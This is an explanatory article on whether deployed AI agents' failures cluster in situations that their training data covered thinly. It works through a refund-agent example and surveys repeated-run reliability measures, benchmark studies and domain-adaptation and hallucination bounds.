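# Failure clustering at the edge of training distributions in deployed AI agents, and how it differs from random error

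## What is the edge of an agent's training distribution?

An AI agent is a language model, or some other learned system, that acts over several steps through tools or controls. It might look up an order and issue a refund, or edit a file and run the tests. Every agent fails at some of its tasks, but an operator who knows only the success rate can't tell whether the failures are random or clustered. If they are random, every case has the same chance of failure, and the outcome of one run (one attempt at one task) doesn't affect the next. If they are clustered, some identifiable group of cases has a much higher chance of failure than the rest. People often suspect that this group consists of situations that the training data covered thinly, which are called the edge of the training distribution.

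### Where an agent meets data

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes an agent as a model inside a control loop, with an interface, a representation of the current state and a set of permissions. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) formalize the loop. At step *t*, the model picks an action *a*ₜ based on the history *h*ₜ = (*q*, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ₋₁), which contains the user's query *q* and all earlier actions and observations. The environment returns a new observation *o*ₜ, the action and observation are added to the history, and the loop repeats until the task ends. For an agent that handles refunds in an online shop, the query is the customer's message, the actions are look-ups and payments, and the observations are the database's responses. Because the model's input at each step is the whole history, even a plainly worded request can lead to an unfamiliar input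 at the third step, if the database has returned an error code that no training example contained.

Developers train agents in stages, and the data is much broader in some stages than in others. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of large Chinese models, describes a pretraining corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, code, mathematics and long documents, with data from agents at work added partway through. The model then trains in a much smaller set of task environments, which are simulated workplaces where a program checks whether the agent reached its goal. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for this later training, starts its general agent stage with 10,000 tasks in 1,000 synthetic environments and keeps about 2,000 of the tasks after filtering. In one environment that imitates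 a music service, a task asks for a playlist of an artist's most popular tracks, and the agent earns 1 if the server ends in the right state and 0 otherwise. *EnvSched* (2026) lists two smaller collections, one with 85 environments and the other with 191.

Last, the operator, the firm that deploys the agent, writes its instructions, connects its tools and tries it on some test cases. This usually doesn't change the model's parameters, but it determines which situations anyone has checked. So a request may be common at one stage and rare at another. For example, many web pages discuss refunds, but perhaps no training environment included a shop with the operator's particular rules.

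### Dense regions, thin regions and held-out tests

A distribution is a set of possible situations together with how often each occurs. The training distribution is the mix from which developers drew the training data, and it is usually lopsided. For example, *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that in FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, the 500 most frequent words make up about 58% of all tokens and the top 2,500 about 75%. Frequent words form a dense region of the distribution, and the rare words that share the remaining quarter form a thin one. Nobody has a comparable count for whole situations, but they are probably spread no more evenly.

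Developers usually check a trained system with a held-out test, setting aside a random portion of the data before training and measuring performance on it afterwards. This gives a fair estimate of average performance if the work in service resembles the training data, but it gives very little information about situations that are rare in the data. If one kind of situation makes up one case in a thousand, a held-out test of 1,000 cases contains one of them on average and has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing none. An agent that fails on every such case loses only a tenth of a percentage point from its average score. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) conclude in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that random testing may rarely include the conditions that account for most of the risk, so testers should look for those conditions deliberately.

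### Why the edge is not a border

The obvious way to draw the edge is around the convex hull of the training data, which in two dimensions is the shape a rubber band takes when stretched around pins on a board. Predicting at a new point inside the hull, among known points, is interpolation, and predicting outside it is extrapolation.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, show that this line is no use for data with many dimensions, where each item is a long list of numbers. They cite a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in *d* dimensions. As *d* grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull of *N* earlier ones goes to 1 if *N* is greater than 2^(*d*/2)/*d*, and to 0 if *N* is smaller. As a rough guide, the threshold at *d* = 100 is about 11 trillion points. Real images behave similarly. Balestriero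 and colleagues used a pretrained network to turn each ImageNet picture into 512 numbers. When they kept 10 of those numbers, chosen at random, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 20 numbers, 26% did, and with 30, only 1% did. Image classifiers nonetheless do well on such test images. If "beyond the edge" meant "outside the hull", practically every input would be beyond the edge, including those a model handles well.

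Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometry and disputes what follows from it. The experiments used small image classifiers whose last hidden layer has 128 units, and a second network that compressed the activity of that layer and rebuilt it. Eight numbers, sometimes four, were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy, and in this compressed space most test images did lie inside the hull. With 16 numbers only about half did, which made a useful comparison possible. Distance to the nearest training example predicted whether the classifier would be right. Hull membership did not do so reliably. Test images far from any training example were prone to error even inside the hull, and close ones outside it tended to come out right. (For some measures of distance, the weakest pairing of network and dataset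 broke the pattern.)

The two papers disagree about whether networks interpolate, but they agree that the hull is a poor guide to performance. Their numbers come from small classifiers of digits and thumbnails and do not carry over to agents. The edge therefore has to mean a region of low density, where training examples are few, or of low similarity, where even the nearest example is unlike the new case. This edge is gradual, and its location depends on how one measures similarity. For example, "I have not received my refund" and "I have now received my refund" differ by one letter but call for opposite actions.

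### Measuring familiarity without the data

Measuring density directly requires the training data, which companies mostly do not release. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators and found a mean score of 41, down 17 points in a year, with training data still among the weak areas. European law now requires a public summary of training content, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. AIAL's online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 80 published summaries and 46 models for which one seems to be missing. AIAL grades the summary for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AIAL, 2026) reported that most providers name Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version they used, and that none had named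 the specific websites they crawled. Summaries like these are not detailed enough to show how many refund disputes a model was trained on.

Researchers use proxies to estimate how well training data covers a task. When the corpus is open, they can count relevant documents. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) counted how many of some 97 million documents in the public training data of nanochat, a family of small models, answered each of several thousand quiz questions. Accuracy was more than twice as high on questions with more than fifty such documents as on questions with one to five, though the smallest models, at about 561 million parameters, answered almost nothing correctly at any frequency. For closed models, researchers have to count something public instead. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) used the number of GitHub projects tagged with each programming language.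 Python had 684,596, and Shakespeare, a language whose programs read like stage plays, had 11. These counts are only indirect evidence about any company's corpus, but code in Shakespeare is unlikely to be common in one.

Another proxy is input likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to the text it receives. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) links the two proxies by comparing the probabilities that models assign to words with counts of word sequences in their training corpora. Likelihood can be measured without access to the corpus, but odd spelling lowers it even when the task is ordinary. A related approach measures activity inside the model. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), Suresh, Stanley and colleagues note that it is hard to say what lies outside a very large model's training data. They therefore began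 with a small model trained only on children's stories free of typing errors, so any such errors were new to it. When every word contained an error, nearly 30% more of the internal features they tracked became active.

Release date is the crudest proxy, but in one way the safest, because a problem published after developers gathered the training data cannot be in it. The coding benchmark LiveCodeBench keeps adding new problems for this reason. But a recent case can still be of a familiar kind. A refund request sent this morning is newer than any training corpus, yet most such requests closely resemble many earlier ones.

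### Unfamiliar, difficult, high-stakes

People who talk about "edge cases" tend to run three properties together. The refund agent, an invented example, shows how they come apart.

A customer returns a $6 mug bought with a type of voucher that the shop introduced last week. This request is unfamiliar because nothing in training looked like it, but the rule is one line long (reissue the voucher) and little money is at stake. Another customer returns two of five items from an order with a percentage discount, a free-shipping threshold and a split payment. This request is difficult because the calculation is long and easy to get wrong, but training contained thousands like it and the sums are small. A third customer returns an unopened $9,000 watch within the return period, with the receipt. This request is familiar and simple, but an error would be expensive.

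High stakes should be treated separately from unfamiliarity. Pan and colleagues approximate risk as the probability of a violation times its expected severity if one occurs, and clustering concerns only the probability. Unfamiliarity is harder to separate from difficulty in practice. To do so, Sharma and Chopra graded the difficulty of 80 programming problems from descriptions that mention no particular language, before testing any model, and then posed the same problems in different languages. The best of their five models, from early 2026 and before, solved all 80 in Python, but no method got above 11.2% in any of the five obscure languages. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that the designers of those languages made them awkward on purpose, so some of that drop reflects difficulty as well as unfamiliarity.

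### Two kinds of drift

The cases an agent handles can also drift away from its training data after deployment, in two main ways. In covariate shift, some kinds of request become more common and others less, while the right response to each stays the same. If the shop starts selling furniture, for example, requests about damaged deliveries might go from rare to routine. In concept shift, the correct action for the same input changes. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a negative word that becomes slang for something good. Lv and colleagues created a concept shift for agents by changing a tool to multiply a value by 0.1 instead of 0.5, while keeping its name and interface. They did this to find out whether the agent follows the tool's updated description or the rule from training.

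For the shop, concept shift might be a cut in the return period from 30 days to 14. A refund request on day 20 looks the same as it did last month, but approving it is now a mistake. If the operator adds the new period to the agent's instructions, the agent's full input changes and includes the information it needs. Otherwise, the agent gets the request wrong even though it lies in the densest part of the training distribution. Covariate shift can move inputs toward the edge of that distribution, where a measure of familiarity might detect them, but concept shift can occur without any change in the inputs.

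### The refund agent in numbers

Suppose the refund agent receives 10,000 requests a day, 9,500 familiar and 500 unfamiliar. It fails on 1% of the familiar requests and 21% of the unfamiliar ones. The last column shows the failures we would expect from an agent with the same overall failure rate but random errors.

| Requests | Number per day | Failures, clustered | Failures, random at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
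| Familiar | 9,500 | 95 | 190 |
| Unfamiliar | 500 | 105 | 10 |
| All | 10,000 | 200 | 200 |

Both agents succeed 98% of the time, but in the clustered one, the 5% of requests that are unfamiliar produce slightly more than half of the failures. Its overall failure rate therefore also depends on how many requests are unfamiliar. If unfamiliar requests double to 1,000 while the total stays at 10,000, the clustered agent fails on 90 familiar requests and 210 unfamiliar ones. Its failure rate rises from 2% to 3% even though the agent has not changed. The agent with random error still fails on 200 requests.

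An operator who has not sorted the requests sees only the bottom row. The 21% is also an average. Each of the 500 unfamiliar requests might fail about one time in five, so that a second attempt would often succeed, or 105 of them might fail on every attempt while the other 395 never fail.

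## How can clustered failure be told apart from random error?

The simplest way to tell clustered failure from random error is to give the agent the same tasks more than once. Suppose each task *i* has a failure probability *q*ᵢ, the share of runs that would fail if the agent attempted the task very many times. Under random error all the *q*ᵢ are equal, and under clustered failure some are much higher than others. A single failed run fits either pattern, because the task's *q*ᵢ could be 2% or 100%. With two runs per task, the patterns start to differ.

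### Running the refund requests twice

A familiar request to the refund agent fails on 1% of runs, so it fails twice in a row with probability 0.01² = 0.0001. For an unfamiliar request the figure is 0.21² = 0.0441. Weighting these by the case mix gives 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.0441 = 0.0023. So 0.23% of requests, or 23 a day, fail both times. An agent with random error at the same overall rate would fail twice on 0.02² = 0.04% of requests, or 4 a day. Put differently, a request that has failed once fails again 11.5% of the time, when random error would make it 2%. (The second run has to use a copy of the shop's database, or some customers will get their money twice.)

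The double failures also help locate the problem, because unfamiliar requests produce about 22 of the 23, compared with 105 of the 200 failures on a first run.

This test needs many requests when failures are rare. On a test set of 200, the expected number of double failures is 0.46 for the clustered agent and 0.08 for the other, so most tests of that size would find none for either agent.

### What the usual measures pick up

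The intraclass correlation, or ICC, comes from psychology and medicine, where researchers use it to check whether repeated measurements of the same person agree. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, applied it to agents. It is the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

For pass/fail results, σ_b² is the variance of *q*ᵢ across tasks, and σ_w² is the average of *q*ᵢ(1 − *q*ᵢ), the variance between runs of one task. The two add up to *q̄*(1 − *q̄*), where *q̄* is the overall failure rate. The ICC is 0 if all tasks have the same failure probability and 1 if every task always fails or never fails.

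For the refund agent, σ_b² is 0.0023 − 0.0004 = 0.0019 and the total variance is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, so the ICC is about 0.10. Under the guidelines that Mustahsan and colleagues adopt, an ICC below 0.50 counts as poor reliability, which they take to mean that the agent is highly inconsistent or that the tasks don't differ enough in difficulty. Neither explanation would lead an operator to suspect that one group of requests fails 21 times as often as the rest. The ICC is low because even unfamiliar requests succeed 79% of the time, so most of the variance comes from differences between runs of the same request.

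The ICC is easier to interpret when converted into the chance that a task which failed once will fail again, which is *q̄* + ICC × (1 − *q̄*), where *q̄* is the failure rate. An ICC of 0.10 raises that chance from 2% to nearly 12% when the failure rate is 2%, but only from 50% to 55% when the failure rate is 50%. The ICC therefore tells readers little unless they also know the failure rate.

Benchmark reports more often use pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^*k*, the probability that all *k* succeed. For a given success rate, clustering lowers pass@*k* because the agent keeps failing some tasks however many times it tries. It raises pass^*k* because the failures fall on fewer tasks, so more tasks succeed on every run. If every task either always failed or always succeeded, both metrics would equal the success rate. A wide gap between them therefore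 indicates that results on the same task vary from run to run.

The last measure, outcome consistency, comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by a Princeton group (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). They run each task several times, compute its observed success rate *p*, and average (2*p* − 1)² over the tasks. A task scores 1 if its runs all agree and 0 if they split evenly. An earlier version of the formula wrongly gave 0 to every task whose runs disagreed at all, as Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains. It divided an estimate of the variance by *p*(1 − *p*) and subtracted the ratio from 1, but the estimate was too large by a factor of *K*/(*K* − 1), where *K* is the number of runs. The ratio therefore exceeded 1 whenever runs disagreed, and the program replaced the resulting negative scores with 0. A task with four successes in five runs scored 0 under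 the old formula and scores 0.36 under the new one.

The table applies these measures to three refund agents, all with a 98% success rate. The first has random error. The other two fail on 1% of runs for familiar requests and an average of 21% for unfamiliar ones. They differ only in whether the failures on unfamiliar requests are spread evenly across those requests or come from 105 that always fail.

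| Measure | Random at 2% | Every unfamiliar request at 21% | 105 unfamiliar requests always fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double failures per 10,000 requests | 4 | 23 | 106 |
| ICC | 0 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| pass^5 | 90.4% | 91.9% | 94.3% |
| pass@5 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 98.95% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

Outcome consistency barely differs between the three agents. At a 98% success rate it can't fall below 0.92, because nearly all runs succeed and therefore agree. The count of double failures distinguishes the agents best and is the easiest measure to explain to an operator.

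Most benchmarks run each task once, which makes sense for estimating an average success rate. With *n* tasks and *T* runs of each, Mustahsan and colleagues give the variance of the estimated rate as σ_b²/*n* + σ_w²/(*nT*), where σ_b² is the variance between tasks and σ_w² is the variance between runs of the same task. If the budget fixes the total number of runs *nT*, only the first term can change, and it is smallest when every run goes to a new task. But with one run per task, a tester can't separate σ_b² from σ_w², and so can't tell whether failures cluster without already knowing which groups of tasks to compare.

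### Repeated runs of real agents

GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Mustahsan and colleagues ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each of its 165 questions. The ICC ranged from 0.304, for GPT-4o on the hardest of three difficulty levels, to 0.774, for GPT-5 on the easiest. On 50 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark that requires combining several documents, the ICCs of eight model set-ups were between 0.496 and 0.735.

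These values are far from what random error would produce. GPT-5 failed on about 38% of its runs at the easiest level, but by the formula above, a question that it failed once had about an 86% chance of failing again, compared with 38% if its errors were random. Even the 0.304 is less random than Mustahsan and colleagues suggest when they describe it as 70% trial-to-trial randomness and call single-run results at that level essentially unreliable. GPT-4o succeeded on only 6.6% of those runs, but a question that it had answered correctly once had about a 35% chance of being answered correctly again, more than five times the average.

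Which model is more consistent on these hardest questions depends on the measure. GPT-5 had an ICC of 0.629, about twice GPT-4o's, and Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that it is much more consistent as well as more accurate. But their figures imply that GPT-5's variance between runs of the same question was also about twice as large (0.094 against 0.044). On the Princeton measure, GPT-5 would score about 0.62 and GPT-4o about 0.83. GPT-4o varies less between runs because it nearly always fails. GPT-5's success rate ranges from near zero on some questions to near 100% on others, and this larger variance between questions gives it the higher ICC.

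Two features of the experiment could inflate the ICCs. A run that exceeded 120 seconds counted as wrong, so a question could fail on every run just because it takes a long time. The estimate also tends to be too high when there are few runs, because the average of two runs still contains a lot of chance variation, which the formula counts as a difference between questions. GPT-4o's ICC on the hardest level fell from 0.428 with two runs to 0.304 with 64.

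Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with five runs per task. They used GAIA and τ-bench, a simulated customer-service desk where agents change bookings and issue refunds. They found low outcome consistency across all models, with agents that can solve a task often failing to do so consistently. The scores on the Princeton tracker run from 0.55 to 0.87, which is much lower than an operator would want but also much higher than random error would produce. An agent with a 50% chance on every task would score about 0.2 with five runs, rather than 0, because five runs can't split evenly and often split lopsidedly by luck. The agent with the lowest score, 0.55, had an accuracy of 50.3%, so its failures were far from evenly spread across tasks. The least accurate agent in the tracker's table, at 16.7%, scored 0.80.

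The largest set of repeated runs comes from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems on software tasks that human engineers have also completed while being timed. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed its data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. When an AI attempted the same task repeatedly, it either succeeded on every run or failed on every run in 83% of cases. The figure would be about 60% if every run were independent and an AI's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes a human.

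The 83% includes unanimous successes, and the comparison is with a model that ignores every difference between tasks except their length. If two tasks each take an engineer an hour, the same AI may find one trivial and the other impossible, which would make its runs on each task unanimous. So the gap between 60% and 83% shows that tasks of equal length have very different failure probabilities, but not that runs influence each other. Nguyen and Fithian then built a fuller model that gives each task its own difficulty. They still included a correlation between runs of the same AI on the same task, because one number for each task and one for each AI can't account for an AI being unusually good or bad at a particular task.

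Runs can also agree because the agent has little randomness. An agent with none gives the same outcome every time, so its ICC is 1 even if the tasks it fails have nothing in common. Rabanser and colleagues reduced randomness in their agents by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero wherever the developer allowed it. They acknowledge that this may overstate reliability. Repeating identical input therefore can't establish that failures cluster in a particular kind of task. To test that, the tester has to vary the task slightly and see whether the failure persists.

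### Failures that follow a single number

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* ("five nines" means 99.999%), Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) took nine word problems from GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school math problems, and turned the names, objects and numbers into parameters, which gave roughly 100,000 variants of each problem. In one problem, somebody makes coffee with teaspoons of sugar and cups of water in a given ratio, and the model must work out the number of teaspoons from the combined total. They tested three small models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b at its low reasoning setting, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each model answered a variant several times and the majority answer counted, with ties treated as failures.

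In some templates, a single parameter value accounted for most of the failures:

| Model | Problem | Value | Share of failures | Share if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Sugar and water | 1 cup of water in the ratio | 86% | 1 in 15 |
| gpt-oss-20b (low) | Colored juggling balls | 2/7 of the balls are blue | 82% | 1 in 31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Fruit harvest | A field of 35 units | 81% | 1 in 9 |

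The same mistake recurs in the written solutions. When the ratio contained one cup of water, Qwen tended to convert the cup into teaspoons, citing standard US measurements, although the problem needs no conversion. The gpt-oss model computed 84 × 2/7 as 12 instead of 24, but handled most other fractions correctly. Gemini got 35 × 43 wrong. Changing the names or the drink made little difference, so these failures belong to an identifiable group of cases, which repeated runs alone could not have shown.

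The concentration usually increased with the number of votes, because voting removes most of the scattered failures and leaves the ones that repeat. If a variant fails on 20% of single runs, the chance of eight or more wrong answers in 16 votes is 0.7%, so the vote nearly always succeeds. If a variant fails on 80% of runs and the wrong answers agree, the vote fails more than 99% of the time.

Kim and colleagues measured concentration by total variation distance, the share of failures that would have to move to other parameter values to make the distribution even. For Gemini's harvest problem, the distance for the most uneven parameter rose from 0.747 with the smallest vote to 0.983 with the largest. Part of such a rise may come from having fewer failures to count. Ten failures can fall on at most ten of a parameter's fifty values, so the distance would be at least 0.8 even if they fell there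 by chance. The single values in the table are more convincing evidence of clustering, because in each case most of the failures fall on one value out of a short list and the same mistake recurs.

The strength of clustering varied across models and problems. On a problem about popcorn, Gemini failed on 2.6% of variants even after voting, and the distance stayed near 0.2 regardless of the number of votes. Failures were generally more concentrated when they were rarer. Nine of the 27 combinations of model and problem produced too few failures to analyze.

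The study's practical aim was to measure very low failure rates with relatively few tests. To estimate a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million, a tester who samples variants evenly needs about ten million of them. Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, which searches for the failures first. It begins by drawing every parameter value with equal probability. After each round, it makes the values in the failed variants somewhat more likely to be drawn in the next. After ten rounds, it mostly draws variants that tend to fail, with some even sampling mixed in so that it doesn't miss failures elsewhere.

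Counting failures in such a sample would make the model look far worse than it is, so each failure gets a weight:

estimated failure rate = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*Z*ᵢ) × *P*(*Z*ᵢ)/*Q*(*Z*ᵢ)

Here *f* is 1 if variant *Z*ᵢ failed and 0 otherwise, *P* is the variant's probability under even sampling, and *Q* is its probability under the learned sampler. If the learned sampler is ten times as likely to draw a variant as even sampling, each failure on that variant gets a weight of one tenth.

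The sampler did best for Gemini on the harvest problem with 16 votes, where it reached the same precision as even sampling with 156 times fewer samples. With four votes on the same problem, the reduction was only 1.06 times. Most other reductions were between 1 and 17 times. The size of the reduction is a rough measure of clustering, since no sampler can beat even sampling when failures are spread evenly. For Gemini on the popcorn problem, the factor stayed close to 1.

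The method also separated models that would score about the same on an ordinary benchmark. On a problem about the lengths of fish, all three models were more than 99.9% accurate with 16 votes, but Qwen's failure rate (0.061%) was 2.4 times that of gpt-oss (0.025%). Kim and colleagues warn that the method may work less well without voting, where failures are less consistent, and an agent that issues refunds normally acts on its first run. Kim and colleagues also tested only small models on problems with no tools and no sequence of actions, so the 81–86% figures are evidence that strong clustering can occur, but little evidence of how common it is among deployed agents.

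### Why long runs look more random

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, seem to have found the opposite. They split a model's error into squared bias, which is the error of its average answer, and variance, which is how far individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is their term for variance as a share of total error. It is 0 if a model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its errors are all scatter. They drew at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, safety questions, and SWE-bench, where agents repair real software and unit tests check the result.

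The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were, meaning that variance made up a larger share of the error. Hägele and colleagues call this their most robust finding. Models reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared responses to the same question. Responses of above-median length were more incoherent than the rest but about as accurate. Model size did not have a uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their incoherence stayed level or rose.

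The reason for the link with length is disputed. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, a LessWrong forum post, argues that the questions might explain it, because a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the answer options than a short one, whichever model produces it. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM objects to the word "incoherence" and points out that a model with almost no errors can still have an incoherence score close to 1 if those errors are scattered. A reply from the paper's side agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead.

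The finding is compatible with clustering on either explanation. Suppose each run is recorded only as a pass or a failure. A task with failure probability *q* then has an error of *q*, a squared bias of *q*² and a variance of *q*(1 − *q*). Error-incoherence, the total variance over all tasks divided by the total error, is therefore one minus the chance that a failed task fails again. The refund agent's failures cluster heavily on unfamiliar requests, but its error-incoherence is still 1 − 0.115, or about 0.89, because an unfamiliar request usually succeeds on the next attempt. An agent with random error would have an error-incoherence of 0.98.

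The measures diverge further when they take into account how an answer is wrong. Hägele and colleagues score a software repair by which unit tests it passes. Suppose a repair has to pass two tests, and half of the agent's attempts pass only the first while the other half pass only the second. Every attempt fails to fix the software, so the failures are perfectly consistent if only outcomes count. But the average result is half a pass on each test, and exactly half of the error is variance. Similarly, an agent handling a refund request that involves the new voucher might pay out cash on one run, refuse on the next and issue two vouchers on the third. The request would count as a certain failure by outcome, even though the agent's actions followed no pattern.

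In both studies, combining answers did not remove consistent errors. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several samples from o4-mini on science questions, the variance fell in proportion to the number of samples, but the bias did not change. Similarly, repeated mistakes remained after Kim and colleagues used majority voting. Whether voting across different models would remove them depends on how much the models' mistakes overlap.

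### From clustered tasks to the edge of the training data

None of this shows that failures cluster at the edge of the training distribution. The agents on GAIA and on METR's tasks fail much more on some tasks than on others, but an agent can fail a task every time because the task needs many steps, the grader is wrong or the agent runs out of time. An ICC is computed only from successes and failures, so it can't distinguish unfamiliar tasks from familiar but difficult ones.

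The school problems come closer because the failing group has a name. But Kim and colleagues drew the parameter values evenly from lists they wrote themselves, and they give no evidence that 2/7 or 35 is rare in any model's training data. One cup of water is probably the most ordinary of the fifteen quantities on its list. Qwen seems to have applied a common kitchen conversion to a problem that doesn't call for it. If so, this cluster lies in a dense region of the training data and comes from overlearning that conversion.

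In the refund example, unfamiliar requests fail more often by assumption. A real operator with 23 double failures would have to find out what they had in common, which might be split payments, a difficult but familiar kind of request. To link the failures to the edge of the training distribution, the operator would need to choose a measure of familiarity before anyone looks at the results, then compare familiar and unfamiliar requests of about the same difficulty.

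## Why would failures gather where training data is thin?

### Average loss gives rare cases little weight

Training puts little pressure on a model to get rare cases right. A training program adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss, where the loss is a number that measures how bad one output is. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A survey on domain adaptation theory*, write the average as

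(1/*m*) Σ ℓ(*h*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

Here *m* is the number of training examples, *h* is the model, *x*ᵢ is an input, *y*ᵢ is its correct output, and ℓ is the loss. Every example has equal weight, so a group of cases affects the average in proportion to its share of the examples.

Suppose the refund agent trained on the same mix of requests that it receives in service, with a loss of 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Its average loss is then its overall failure rate, 2%. Cutting the failure rate on familiar requests from 1.0% to 0.8% lowers the average by 0.19 percentage points (0.95 × 0.2). Getting the same gain from unfamiliar requests takes a cut 19 times as large, from 21% to 17.2% (0.05 × 3.8).

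How far this pushes failures onto rare cases depends on how much model capacity each improvement takes. Suppose halving the failure rate always takes the same amount of capacity, whether the requests are familiar or unfamiliar. If the two rates start out equal, using capacity on familiar requests lowers the average failure rate much more, so training improves those first. The advantage disappears once both groups produce the same number of failures, which happens when their failure rates are inversely proportional to their frequencies. The refund agent, with 95 familiar and 105 unfamiliar failures a day, is close to that point.

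This reasoning applies only if the two groups compete for something limited. A model with enough capacity and enough examples of both kinds can bring both error rates close to zero. Developers can also give rare cases extra weight if they can identify them.

### A limit on error in a new domain

For cases from a different distribution altogether, there is a well-known theorem by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns a classifier that learns from one distribution, the source, and then works on another, the target. *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023) gives it in this form:

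target error ≤ source error + ½*d* + β

*Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) defines the distance *d* between the two distributions using the rules that the classifier could have learned. Any two of those rules disagree on some share of cases in the source and some share in the target, and *d* is twice the largest difference between those two shares across all pairs of rules. The last term, β, is the lowest combined error, source plus target, that any single rule achieves. It is small only if one rule can fit both distributions.

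In the refund example, familiar requests are the source and unfamiliar requests are the target. Suppose the agent only decides whether to pay the customer's card. One rule is to pay the card every time, and another is to refund customers in whatever form they paid. If customers paid by card in every familiar request and with the new voucher in 20% of unfamiliar ones, the two rules never disagree on the source and disagree on 20% of the target. If no other pair of rules has a larger difference between its disagreement rates on the source and target, ½*d* is 20%. The form-of-payment rule is right in every case, so β is 0. An agent that fails on 1% of familiar requests can therefore fail on at most 21% of unfamiliar ones.

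But an agent that never fails on an unfamiliar request also satisfies the inequality, so the theorem allows for failures in the target domain without predicting them. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) therefore goes too far in interpreting the bound to mean that a classifier generalizes less well as *d* and the joint error grow. Growth in these terms raises the upper limit on the error, but not necessarily the error itself.

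For a large neural network, the theorem's ceiling on the failure rate is probably too high to be useful. If the network can tell familiar requests from unfamiliar ones, it can represent two rules that agree on every familiar request and disagree on every unfamiliar one. Then ½*d* is 100%, so the ceiling doesn't rule out any failure rate.

The theorem is more useful as a reminder that distance is not the only source of error. In concept shift, such as when the shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14, *d* is 0 because the requests stay the same. But any rule that sees only the request will be wrong about a return on day 20 either before or after the change. If 10% of requests arrive between day 15 and day 30, β is at least 10%. Nobody can calculate β without knowing the right answers in the target, so Redko and colleagues list this bound among those with a term that cannot be estimated.

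### Facts that occur only once

For one kind of knowledge, theory does predict failure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, consider facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays. Knowing a thousand birthdays doesn't help anyone work out another. They prove a lower bound on the error rate of a base model, meaning a model after pretraining and before any further training. With at least 99% probability,

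error rate ≥ *sr* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

*N* is the number of training examples, and *sr*, the singleton rate, is the share of those examples whose question appears only once in the data. A famous birthday that appears a thousand times adds a thousand to the denominator. |*E*| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays, and δ measures miscalibration.

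Questions that occur only once in the training data matter because they indicate how many others never occurred. If 20 of the 100 birds somebody sees on a walk are each the only one of their species, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is roughly 20%, by an estimate Alan Turing devised. Likewise, if 20% of training examples concern facts that appear only once, about 20% of future questions will concern facts missing from that data, and the model can only guess or decline to answer.

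The other terms in the bound can be large. With 100 million examples, a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the bound for birthdays is 18%. With one million examples it is under 8%, and with 10,000 it is negative and therefore uninformative. Kalai and colleagues also show that an efficient algorithm can achieve an error rate close to the singleton rate, but above it. A model that memorized every fact it saw and guessed at the rest would have about the same error rate, and all its errors would be on questions missing from the training data.

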